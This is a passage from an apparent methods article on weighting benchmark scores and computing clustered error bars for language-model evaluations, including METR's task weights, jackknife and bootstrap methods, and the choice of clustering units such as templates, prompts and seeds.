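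However, precision is only one of three motives that Solon and colleagues discuss for weighting an estimate of a causal effect. For descriptive statistics, they give a simpler rule: weight if the sample needs it to represent the target population. A benchmark score is a descriptive statistic, so an evaluator should choose the target population before considering precision. The right weights may be neither equal nor proportional to cluster size. If a tenth of real requests are about law, the law questions should have a tenth of the weight, however many the benchmark contains.

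### Subject averages and METR's task families

In machine learning, an average over items is a micro-average, and an average over category means is a macro-average. MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, has 57 subjects, but professional law alone supplies 1,534 of its 14,042 questions. Law therefore has 11% of the weight in the micro-average and under 2% in the macro-average. If a model is 20 points worse at law than at everything else, that weakness lowers its micro-average by 2.2 points and its macro-average by 0.4.

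Some benchmark builders set the category weights when they choose the items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The builders removed items with highly sensitive keywords, then cut each of the seven categories to 300 questions, partly because of rate limits on commercial models. Because the categories are the same size, the micro-average over all 2,100 questions equals the macro-average of the category means. The pooled score on this subset therefore estimates the per-category target.

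METR, a nonprofit research group that measures AI capabilities, uses weights between the two extremes of equal weight per task and equal weight per family of similar tasks. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. The tasks number about 230, in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a family of one. It would have 16 times the weight if tasks were weighted equally, and the same weight if families were.

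In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still describe the square-root weights as METR's method. They write that equal task weights target a task drawn at random, and equal family weights a family drawn at random. They call the square-root version an intermediate, and it is hard to name a population of tasks that it represents.

Square-root weighting is easier to defend as a way of reducing error. It gives a family of m tasks a total weight of √m, which equals the precision weight m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] when the correlation ρ between tasks in the family is 1/(1 + √m). That is 0.41 for a family of two and 0.20 for a family of 16, which are plausible correlations for similar tasks. The match is only approximate because METR fits a curve instead of taking a mean. On the ten templates above, square-root weights would give a score of 60.4%.

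Task weighting seems to have a moderate effect on METR's results. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) tests a shortcut that estimates the horizon from a model's overall success rate. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimate was usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. METR attributed most of the difference to the task weights.

The choice of weights can also change which statistical method scores best. Nguyen and Fithian used twelve measures to compare methods for estimating horizons, one for each combination of four scoring rules and the three sets of weights. A version in which all AI systems share one slope beat METR's original method on all but one measure, which weights tasks equally.

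A task that is alone in its family keeps its full weight, and a few such tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. METR attributed the drop mainly to five AI research tasks from RE-Bench, on which the model had done very well. Judging by their names, each is the only task in its family, which would give it about 4.5 times the weight of a task in a family of twenty.

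The same choice comes up for repeated attempts at one task. All three of Nguyen and Fithian's weightings divide by the number of attempts, so a task doesn't count for more because a model tried it more often. Extra attempts also add little information. Every attempt had the same result in 83% of system-task pairs, whereas about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent.

### Summaries other than the mean

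Some evaluators record whether the model succeeded at least once in each cluster, or every time, instead of taking the cluster's mean. The resulting score estimates a different quantity, even when all the clusters are the same size. In the earlier example with four templates, where the model got 5, 4, 1 and 0 items right out of five, the average of the cluster means is 50%, but the model got at least one item right on 75% of the templates and every item right on 25%.

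When groups are the same size, the average of their averages equals the overall average. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer can differ from the overall share of harmful answers. If each answer to a prompt is independently harmful with probability x, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five is 1 − (1 − x)⁵. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always gives them on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a harmful-answer rate of 1%, but with five answers per prompt, 4.9% of prompts would get at least one harmful answer from the first model, compared with 1% from the second.

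In a real example, the Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive single answers, so a claim about deployment concerns the rate per answer, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

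If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all answers. If the flag depended on some average over a prompt's five answers, those limits don't hold, because a prompt that passed could also have produced a harmful answer. Publishing the number of harmful answers alongside the number of flagged prompts would have given the exact share.

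### Keeping the pooled score and correcting its error

An evaluator who wants the per-item target doesn't have to collapse. The cluster-robust formula applies to the pooled score whatever the cluster sizes, and the evaluator can compute it from the cluster means in three steps:

1. Compute the pooled score s̄ from all the items.
2. For each cluster, compute zⱼ = (mⱼ/m̄)(ȳⱼ − s̄), the distance of its mean from the pooled score, scaled by its relative size.
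3. Divide the standard deviation of the G values of zⱼ by √G.

This is collapsing with the size weights restored, and it includes the G/(G − 1) correction. Bugni and colleagues compute the variance of their per-student estimate from the same scaled distances. Subtracting s̄ before scaling matters because the pooled score divides by the total number of items, which would also change in a new sample of clusters.

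For the ten templates, the results in percentage points are:

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, naive | 71.1 | 3.3 |
| Pooled, cluster-robust | 71.1 | 11.1 |
| Mean of means | 54.0 | 4.0 |

The standard error of 4.0 applies to the score of 54.0. If one program computes the score and another the error bar, it is easy to attach that standard error to the pooled score of 71.1% by mistake, which would make the pooled score look almost three times as precise as it is.

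The 11.1 is a rough estimate. The large template contributes 90% of the sum of squares used to calculate it, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that one template's result.

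## How many clusters does the correction need?

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, computed from only G numbers, one per cluster. With ten templates of equal size whose means are roughly normal, the collapsed standard error S/√G will be between 0.55 and 1.45 times its true value in 95% of samples. This range comes from the chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom and doesn't depend on the number of items per template. If two evaluators each drew ten templates from the same pool, their standard errors would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about a quarter of the time.

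| Clusters | Estimated standard error relative to the true one | 95% multiplier from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 2.26 |
| 14 | 0.62 to 1.38 | 2.16 |
| 30 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 2.05 |
| 250 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 1.97 |

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions but only 14 subjects, so a standard error clustered by subject can easily be off by a third. Adding more questions on the same subjects would not solve this problem.

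Adding more questions per template would improve precision only slightly. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* kept the number of GSM-Symbolic questions at 100 and changed only the number of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. Going from five to ten questions per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the benchmark with 30,000 questions, made up of 20 variants of each of 100 templates in 15 languages. For the overall score, its effective size is much closer to 100 than to 30,000.

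### False alarms with few clusters

Cameron and Miller report false alarm rates from their 2008 simulations with Jonah Gelbach. The simulations tested a regression coefficient at the 5% level, using the usual cluster-robust standard error and the normal critical value of 1.96. The last column of the table below gives the false alarm rate for a benchmark average, which follows from the t distribution if the clusters are equal in size and their means are normal.

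| Clusters | Usual cluster-robust error | Jackknife error | Collapsed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% | 12.2% |

The correction is more reliable for an average than for a regression coefficient, but with five clusters, tests of an average still produce false positives at more than twice the intended rate.

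Bigger clusters hardly helped. With ten clusters, the test rejected 12.6% of the time when each had 10 observations and 11.5% when each had 100. Unequal cluster sizes had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 18.3% when five clusters had 10 observations and five had 50.

It is therefore hard to say how many clusters are enough. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean anywhere from under 20 to under 50 clusters of equal size, and more if the sizes vary. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, considers a fixed threshold far too simple, because the answer also depends on how much the clusters differ. Early users of the method often assumed such a threshold, and one well-known textbook mentions 42.

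### The effective number of clusters

Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald proposed a measure that takes these differences into account. Let γⱼ be the variance that cluster j contributes to the estimate. The effective number of clusters is

G* = (Σⱼ γⱼ)² / Σⱼ γⱼ²

G* equals G if every cluster contributes the same amount, and approaches 1 if one cluster contributes nearly everything. For a pooled score, γⱼ is proportional to mⱼ[1 + (mⱼ − 1)ρ], so an evaluator can calculate G* from the cluster sizes and a guess at ρ.

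The benchmark in the previous section had one template with 100 items and nine with 10 each. Its effective number of clusters is 3.3 if ρ = 0 and only 1.3 if ρ = 0.2. This is why its cluster-robust standard error of 11.1 points was so rough.

Cameron and Miller describe a study of how injury risk affects wages, with 5,960 workers in 211 industries. The industries vary greatly in size, and if errors are perfectly correlated within each one, the effective number of clusters is only 19. In simulations by Carter and colleagues, tests that used a critical value of 1.96 became unreliable when the effective number fell below 20, so even 211 clusters could be too few.

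Very large clusters cause this problem, but very small ones don't. MacKinnon compares two samples of 20 clusters, 19 of which have 500 observations each. In the first sample, the twentieth cluster has 10 observations, and the sample behaves almost like one with 19 equal clusters. In the second, it has 10,000, so more than half the data come from one cluster and every method is likely to be unreliable. For a pooled score with ρ = 0, the effective numbers of clusters are 19.0 and 3.6, respectively.

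### Larger multipliers and jackknife variances

The simplest remedy for having few clusters is to use the t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. The resulting interval is exact when the clusters are the same size and their means are normally distributed with equal variance. In other cases the multiplier helps but may not be enough.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) used this method for an exam of 889 items from 25 program templates. It used the exam to track four copies of a small model through three rounds of training on problems the model had set itself. With a multiplier based on 24 degrees of freedom, every gain in the first two rounds was clearly above zero. In the third round, only one of the four gains was clearly above zero, at 8.1 points with an interval from 2.7 to 13.6.

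A larger multiplier does not correct a biased variance. The usual formula measures how far each cluster is from the pooled score, but a large cluster pulls the pooled score towards its own mean and so looks less unusual than it is. The jackknife avoids this by leaving out each cluster in turn and measuring how far the score moves:

V = [(G − 1)/G] × Σⱼ (s̄₍ⱼ₎ − s̄)²

where s̄₍ⱼ₎ is the pooled score without cluster j. If the clusters are equal in size, leaving one out changes the score by (s̄ − ȳⱼ)/(G − 1), and the formula reduces to S²/G. Collapsing equal clusters therefore already gives the jackknife standard error.

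When clusters differ in size, the jackknife and the usual formula can give very different standard errors. In the ten-template benchmark, leaving out a small template raises the score from 71.1% to 72.2%, but leaving out the large one lowers it to 50%. The jackknife standard error is 20.2 points, nearly twice the 11.1 points from the usual formula.

If one cluster held almost all the items, the pooled score would nearly equal that cluster's mean, and the usual standard error would be close to zero. In *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, Hansen (2025) proved that the usual intervals have a worst-case coverage of zero, even when the errors are normal. Hansen's version of the jackknife, which omits the factor (G − 1)/G, is never biased downwards. Its worst-case coverage follows from the Cauchy distribution and is about 70% for a multiplier of 1.96. That is still poor, so Hansen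 also widens the interval by calculating degrees of freedom from the data, often fewer than G − 1. Recent versions of Stata include this method.

MacKinnon similarly concludes from simulation evidence that the standard formula never seems preferable. The jackknife with G − 1 degrees of freedom is usually more reliable, but the best formula-based methods seem to be those that, like Hansen's, both rescale the variance and calculate the degrees of freedom. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) note in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the jackknife can sometimes be too cautious.

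### The wild cluster bootstrap

Another approach is to let the data supply the critical value. The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008, tests whether a model's true score could be some value μ₀. For a benchmark average, it works like this:

1. Compute t = (s̄ − μ₀)/SE, using the cluster-robust standard error.
2. Subtract μ₀ from every item score.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster. If it lands heads, leave the cluster's differences alone. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all of them. Then add μ₀ back to obtain an artificial data set.
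4. Compute the t-statistic of the artificial data set against μ₀.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 999. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are at least as large as the real one, ignoring signs.
6. For a 95% interval, try many values of μ₀ and keep those with a p-value of at least 5%.

Reversing a whole cluster at once preserves the correlation between its items. The method assumes that, if μ₀ is the true score, a cluster is about as likely to be a given distance above μ₀ as the same distance below it.

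With very few clusters, the p-values are coarse. Five coins can land in 32 ways, but reversing all five only changes the sign of t, so there are at most 16 different sizes of t to compare. The real data set is one of the 16, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/16, or 6.25%, and the test can't reject at the 5% level. With the four templates in the earlier example, the minimum is 12.5%, and the 95% interval includes every possible score. Six clusters lower the minimum to about 3%. For fewer than ten clusters, Cameron and Miller recommend Matthew Webb's version, which multiplies each cluster by one of six numbers instead of by 1 or −1 and so gives many more possible values.

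*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied the method to a study, treating its 22 tasks as clusters. The p-value of the main result rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, so the ordinary test had overstated the evidence, but the conclusion did not change.

A simpler bootstrap resamples whole clusters with replacement and measures how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers this method. It is much better than treating items as independent, but it works badly with few clusters. On GSM-Symbolic, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. The paper also tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using 40 tasks at a time.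 The intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

Econometricians are still improving these tests. Gafarov and Ura (2026), in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, derive a critical value from the data's estimated skewness and kurtosis, without resampling. In their simulations, it could make a difference with as few as ten clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) proposes a bias-corrected test and applies it to three well-known data sets. When there were few clusters, the corrected test's results sometimes differed substantially from the standard test's, but they generally agreed with the wild cluster bootstrap's.

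### What the t test on cluster means adds

The methods above lack the guarantee that Ibragimov and Müller give for the t test on cluster means. If the means are independent and normal with the same expected value, the test's false positive rate stays at or below the nominal level, even when their variances differ. This holds with two or more clusters for two-sided tests at any level up to 8.3%, which covers 95% intervals. For 90% intervals, it holds only up to 14 clusters.

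The guarantee is another reason to collapse when clusters are few and unequal. It holds even when small clusters have noisier means, whereas the usual cluster-robust test gave 18.3% false alarms with clusters of 10 and 50. Collapsing also leaves the target unchanged if cluster size is unrelated to difficulty. When they are related, large and small clusters have different expected means, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

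The loss of statistical power is modest. In Ibragimov and Müller's benchmark case, with independent data in 16 equal groups, the t test loses at most 5.8 percentage points of power compared with a test that uses the true variance.

But the guarantee can fail badly when most cluster means are 0 or 1. Suppose a model has mastered 90% of all templates, answering every question on those correctly and failing every question on the rest. An evaluator who draws ten templates has a 35% chance of drawing only mastered ones. The score is then 100% and the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true score of 90%. Across all possible draws, the nominal 95% interval covers the true score about 65% of the time. The jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap fail in the same way, because both rely on variation between the cluster means and the ten means are identical.

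### Bayesian intervals for small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using 1.96. They drew 100 true accuracies for each experiment, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 data sets of each size for each accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. For independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that doesn't shrink to zero width at a score of 100%. If the evaluator in the example above counts each template as one question, ten successes out of ten give a Wilson interval from 72% to 100%, which does contain 90%.

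Their clustered experiment gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the true accuracy θ. A parameter d controlled how similar the clusters were, with ρ = 1/(1 + d). Both the naive interval and Miller's clustered interval had the wrong coverage on small data sets. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Computing it takes a few lines of code:

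1. Draw 10,000 pairs of values for θ and d from their prior distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of correct answers in every cluster.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights, and take the range of the middle 95%.

This comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew θ and d from the same priors that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues reran the experiment with other distributions for θ, and the Bayesian interval still did well. But even when they fixed θ, they drew d from the assumed prior, under which ρ averages about 0.6. That prior makes the probability of a ρ below 0.1 about 1 in 8,000, although some real benchmarks have values that low. For a benchmark with weak correlation and few clusters, the interval would probably be too wide, so an evaluator should try a prior that makes small values of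 ρ more likely.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered right-or-wrong data. Anglin has since tested one, which puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula and adjusts the multiplier for the number of clusters. Its coverage was close to 95% in simulations, including some with fewer than 20 clusters where resampling whole clusters gave coverage below 90%. However, the effective sample size depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate well from a handful of clusters.

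### Borrowing ρ from earlier evaluations

An evaluator can sometimes estimate ρ from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* estimated it for GSM-Symbolic using templates from 15 separate source questions, then multiplied the naive standard error by the square root of the Moulton factor. With ten templates, coverage rose to 93%, versus 85% for resampling clusters. For SWE-bench Verified, the paper estimated ρ from the published results of ten other AI systems. Coverage was then 94% to 95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Using results from three earlier systems worked almost as well as using ten.

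The method did less well when the score was instead whether the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage with ten templates was then only 76%, partly because the 15 source questions gave a very noisy estimate of ρ. The value of ρ also depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. For 20 tasks from each of two repositories, those values imply standard errors 1.06 and 1.55 times the naive one.

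## Which shared features should count as clusters?

Every method so far starts from a known list of clusters. But two benchmark items can share a passage, a template, a subject, a prompt wording, a random seed or an author, and an evaluator who clustered by all of these would have no independent data left. Economists face the same choice. They often cluster wage data by state but almost never by gender, even though people of the same gender also tend to have similar wages. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, and that correlation within a group is not enough to decide it.

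### Sampling and assignment

Their simplest case is an average, so it applies directly to benchmark scores. Suppose a company draws 1,000 requests at random from a log of millions and grades a model's answers. The requests fall into 20 topics, with about 50 in each, and the intraclass correlation within topics is 0.1. The Moulton factor is 5.9, so clustering by topic would multiply the naive standard error by √5.9, or about 2.4.

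The naive standard error is correct here because the company picked each request independently, and a second random sample would contain nearly the same mix of topics. Clustering by topic would only make the interval too wide. But if the company first picked 100 users at random and then took ten requests from each, a second sample would contain different users, so the company should cluster by user.

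When an evaluator compares two conditions, the choice of clusters depends on how the conditions are assigned. Suppose the evaluator tests two system prompts on a fixed reading benchmark and gives each question one of the two at random. The questions on a passage then get a mixture of prompts, so the standard error doesn't need to be clustered by passage. If the evaluator instead assigns one prompt to each whole passage, a few hard passages may all get the same prompt, and the standard error has to be clustered by passage.

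In both cases, it helps to imagine repeating the study and ask which features would differ. For sampling, the data alone can't answer this, because a file with 20 topics looks the same whether those are all the topics there are or 20 out of thousands. Abadie and colleagues make the point formally that information about whether the clusters are themselves a sample must come from outside the sample.

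### When the sample contains every cluster

Their main example uses 2,632,838 people from the 2000 US census, in 52 clusters (the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). They regressed the logarithm of earnings on whether a person had attended college and got a coefficient of 0.466. The standard error was 0.0012 assuming people were independent and 0.0269 with clustering by state, about 23 times as large. When they replaced the person's own attendance with an indicator for states where many people had attended, the clustered standard error was 26 times as large as the unclustered one.

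The usual advice, given by Cameron and Miller, is to compute both standard errors and use the clustered one, which is larger here, if they differ appreciably. Abadie and colleagues reject the idea that this does no harm. The clustered formula treats the 52 clusters as a small sample from an infinite population of states, so it counts differences between states in the benefit of college as sampling error, even though the census data include every state. For individual attendance, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0035, three times the unclustered figure and about an eighth of the clustered one.

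They checked the formula by treating the census sample as a whole population and repeatedly reassigning college attendance. The usual clustered standard error averaged more than seven times the true one, and its 95% intervals always contained the true effect. The usual standard error without clustering was less than a third of the true one, and its intervals contained the effect only 47% of the time.

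For a benchmark average, the correction is simple. Let q be the fraction of all relevant clusters that the benchmark contains, and suppose that each cluster could supply unlimited items. With equal clusters,

Var(s̄) = (1 − q)σ²ₐ/G + σ²ₑ/n

If q is near zero, the variance is the clustered variance from the first section. If q = 1, differences between clusters do not contribute to it. In the earlier example with four templates, the standard error falls from 0.238 to 0.176 if only eight templates exist (q = 0.5), and to 0.071 if only those four exist (q = 1).

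An evaluator seldom knows q. Startz and Steigerwald (2023), in *Inference and extrapolation in finite populations with special attention to clustering*, warn that deciding whether to apply such corrections is often subtle, and that the right correction may depend on quantities that are hard to observe. The evaluator may then have only upper and lower bounds on the variance. For the four templates, those bounds would be the squares of 0.071 and 0.238.

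### The case for a model-based view

Many econometricians still choose clusters by starting from the correlations between observations. In the model-based view, a data set is one outcome of a random process, and the aim is to learn about that process. The process generates the state effects, so a new run would produce new ones, even if the sample contains every state. MacKinnon and colleagues say that both this view and the "design-based" view of Abadie and colleagues can inform the choice of clusters, but they follow the model-based view themselves. In *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) acknowledge that clustered standard errors can be too conservative for a finite population, but they keep the traditional approach because they want to learn about the process.

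This is a reasonable position for anyone whose question extends past the data.

 

An economist who wants to predict the benefit of college in 2030 can't treat the states' circumstances in 2000 as fixed. Similarly, most benchmark users care about questions that nobody has written yet. Miller likewise targets the average over an unseen population of questions. Benchmark builders also rarely draw passages or templates from a complete list, so a design-based analysis usually has no real sampling scheme to use.

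The model-based view has its own weakness, which Abadie and colleagues point out: the researcher has to decide which shared effects exist. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb offer a test for part of that decision. Suppose a benchmark has several passages from each document. For an average score, the test works as follows:

1. Take every pair of items from the same document but different passages.
2. Multiply the two items' deviations from the pooled score, and add up the products.
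3. Divide the sum by an estimate of its standard error.

If clustering by passage is enough, the sum should be close to zero. A large positive value means the evaluator should cluster by document. However, MacKinnon and colleagues caution that using a test to choose the clustering level leads to too many false positives, because the test sometimes misses real correlation. The test also can't show whether the documents represent other documents, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement with Abadie and colleagues.

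### Passages, translations and templates

Passages are the clearest case. The builder of a reading test picks a passage and then writes several questions about it, so the questions enter the benchmark as a group. Anthropic lists DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD as popular tests with this structure. The passages are a tiny fraction of all the text a model might read, so q is close to zero and the full clustered standard error applies.

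Translations of the same question also enter a benchmark as a group, so each MGSM problem is a cluster if the claim covers other problems. Languages are a separate grouping that crosses the problems, because every problem appears in every language. They are usually fixed, since the builders chose them by name and users want to know about those languages. They would be random if the claim were about multilingual ability in general, but ten languages chosen for convenience would be weak evidence for that claim.

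Whether templates should count as clusters depends on the claim being made. An evaluator who uses GSM-Symbolic to measure school mathematics wants to know about problems that its templates don't cover, so the templates are clusters. But if a company uses a model only to fill in four standard forms, those forms are the whole population of templates, so they shouldn't count as clusters.

Whether code repositories count as clusters also depends on the claim. The 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified are clusters if the claim is about programming in general, but fixed if it is about bugs in those 12 projects.

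### Subjects as strata

A subject category usually shouldn't count as a cluster, even though its items share a label and have similar difficulty. Benchmark builders typically choose the subjects in advance and include questions from all of them, which makes the subjects what survey statisticians call strata. A new edition would have new questions in the same subjects, so differences between subjects don't contribute to the error.

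Suppose a benchmark has 500 history questions and 500 law questions, and a model gets 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions right. The pooled score is 70%, and there are three possible standard errors:

| Treatment of the two subjects | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Ignored (naive) | 1.45 |
| Strata | 1.30 |
| Clusters | 20 |

Treating the subjects as strata gives a smaller standard error than ignoring them, because the naive formula counts the gap between history and law as noise. The formula for strata is

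Var(s̄) = Σₕ Wₕ²sₕ²/nₕ

where Wₕ is the weight of subject h in the score, sₕ² is the variance of its item scores and nₕ is its number of items. If the questions in a subject share passages, the evaluator should replace sₕ²/nₕ with a clustered variance for that subject.

Economists usually skip this adjustment. Cameron and Miller note that it makes little difference in many regressions, and skipping it only makes the standard errors slightly too large. Treating strata as clusters is a much bigger mistake. For the MMLU-Pro comparison with a ρ of 0.036, clustering by the 14 subjects multiplies the naive standard error by 5.6, while treating them as strata multiplies it by 0.98. The larger standard error is appropriate only for a claim about subjects that MMLU-Pro leaves out.

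### Prompts, scaffolds and judges

A prompt's wording is fixed if the claim is about one deployed product. A bank that has chosen a prompt for its chatbot wants to know how well the model does with that prompt, including any effect of its wording. If the claim is about the model's ability, the wording should count as random, because another evaluator would have written a different prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random. The model is fixed because evaluators choose it deliberately. Temperature is also fixed, and Messing compares it to a drug dose. Wordings are interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, so Messing requires them to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning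 and one that asks for a single letter are different conditions, and an evaluator should report them separately.

An evaluator who has used only one wording can't estimate how much the wording matters. More items won't help, because the same wording affects all of them.

Agent tests raise the same issue with the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) treat the scaffold as part of what is being measured when the claim is about a deployed system, and as a source of error when the claim is about the underlying model. They found that reliability, the share of variation in measured performance that reflects real differences, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking systems with fixed scaffolds and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Each of the nine benchmarks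 in their main data set had only two or three scaffolds, so the data provide much less information about models than about systems.

Some evaluations use other language models as judges. Messing's intervals allow for different judges, so they were wider than necessary when the target was a fixed panel of judges, and contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

The models being tested can also be treated as a random sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Abadie and colleagues on the choice of clusters and argues that ranking language models requires treating the models as clusters. That is right for a general claim about language models based on a panel of 11 to 20. But a user who only wants to know which of two named models scores higher doesn't need to treat them as clusters, because both models are fixed.

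### Decoding, few-shot and training seeds

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, so that a program makes the same random choices each time it runs. "We used one seed" can mean several things. The *CLI Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a common evaluation program, describes a single option that sets four seeds. Three control general-purpose generators, and the fourth controls the choice of few-shot examples, the solved problems that go before a question.

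A decoding seed controls the random choice of words in the model's answer. Using the same seed for every item normally doesn't create a cluster. The model's word probabilities differ from question to question, so the same random numbers lead to different choices, and luck on one item is almost unrelated to luck on the next. In Messing's safety data, random variation between identical calls made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, because it averaged out over all the calls.

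Very short answers are an exception. Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions, half of them true, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 every time. The software restarts the random number generator from the same seed before each question, so every question gets the same first number, and it answers "true" if that number is below the model's probability for "true". If the number is between 0.3 and 0.7, every answer is right. Otherwise, exactly half are. The score has a standard deviation of 24.5 points, compared with 1.4 if each question had its own random number. Starting the generator only once, at the beginning of the run, avoids this.

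If a few-shot seed selects one set of examples to go before every question, an unhelpful set may lower the whole score. The set counts as random if the claim covers other sets, and as fixed if the product will always use this one. If the program draws new examples for each question, most of their effect averages out across questions.

A training seed sets the model's initial weights or the order of its training data, so changing it produces a different model. The seed is fixed when a claim is about one released model, but when the claim is about a training method, each training run is a single draw, however many questions the evaluator asks. With three runs, as in Nadaf's experiment, a 95% t interval across runs would extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean.

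### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The items themselves can also be fixed or random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, names the target in each case. With fixed items, the target is benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. With random items, it is generalized accuracy, which is the model's performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained.

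The earlier variance formula for repeated answers, [Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K]/N, applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the Var(x) term, which measures differences between questions, disappears. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 1,000 questions, the standard errors in points are:

| Answers per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | All answers treated as independent |
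|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Treating repeated answers as independent makes the error bars too narrow for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Estimating error bars for benchmark accuracy takes at least two answers per question, because a single answer doesn't show how consistent the model is.

If a claim is only about accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, the passages are fixed along with the questions, so there is no reason to cluster by passage. For such a claim about DROP, even Miller's naive standard error of 0.44 points is too large.

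Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be reliably better on the published questions without good evidence that it would be better on new ones. The researchers also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and model ability together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

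The same models separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They were more consistent on each question about data tables than on each one about logical fallacies, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating the questions would therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more for the fallacy task, while the table task would benefit more from new questions.

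### Common features and when they are random

| Feature | Typical structure | When it counts as random |
|---|---|---|
| Passage or document | Questions nested in passages | The claim covers other texts, as it usually does |
| Translated problem | Versions nested in problems; languages crossed with problems | Problems: the claim covers other problems. Languages: only if it covers other languages |
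| Template | Items nested in templates | The claim covers templates that nobody has written |
| Code repository | Tasks nested in repositories | The claim covers other projects |
| Subject category | Items nested in subjects | Only if the claim covers other subjects; otherwise the subjects are strata |
| Prompt wording | Crossed with items | The claim is about the model's ability, not one deployed prompt |
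| Scaffold | Crossed with tasks | The claim is about the underlying model, not one system |
| Judge model | Crossed with items | The claim covers other judges |
| Decoding seed | Separate noise for each answer, nested in items | Always, but it rarely links different items |
| Few-shot seed | Crossed with items if all share one set of examples | The claim covers other sets of examples |
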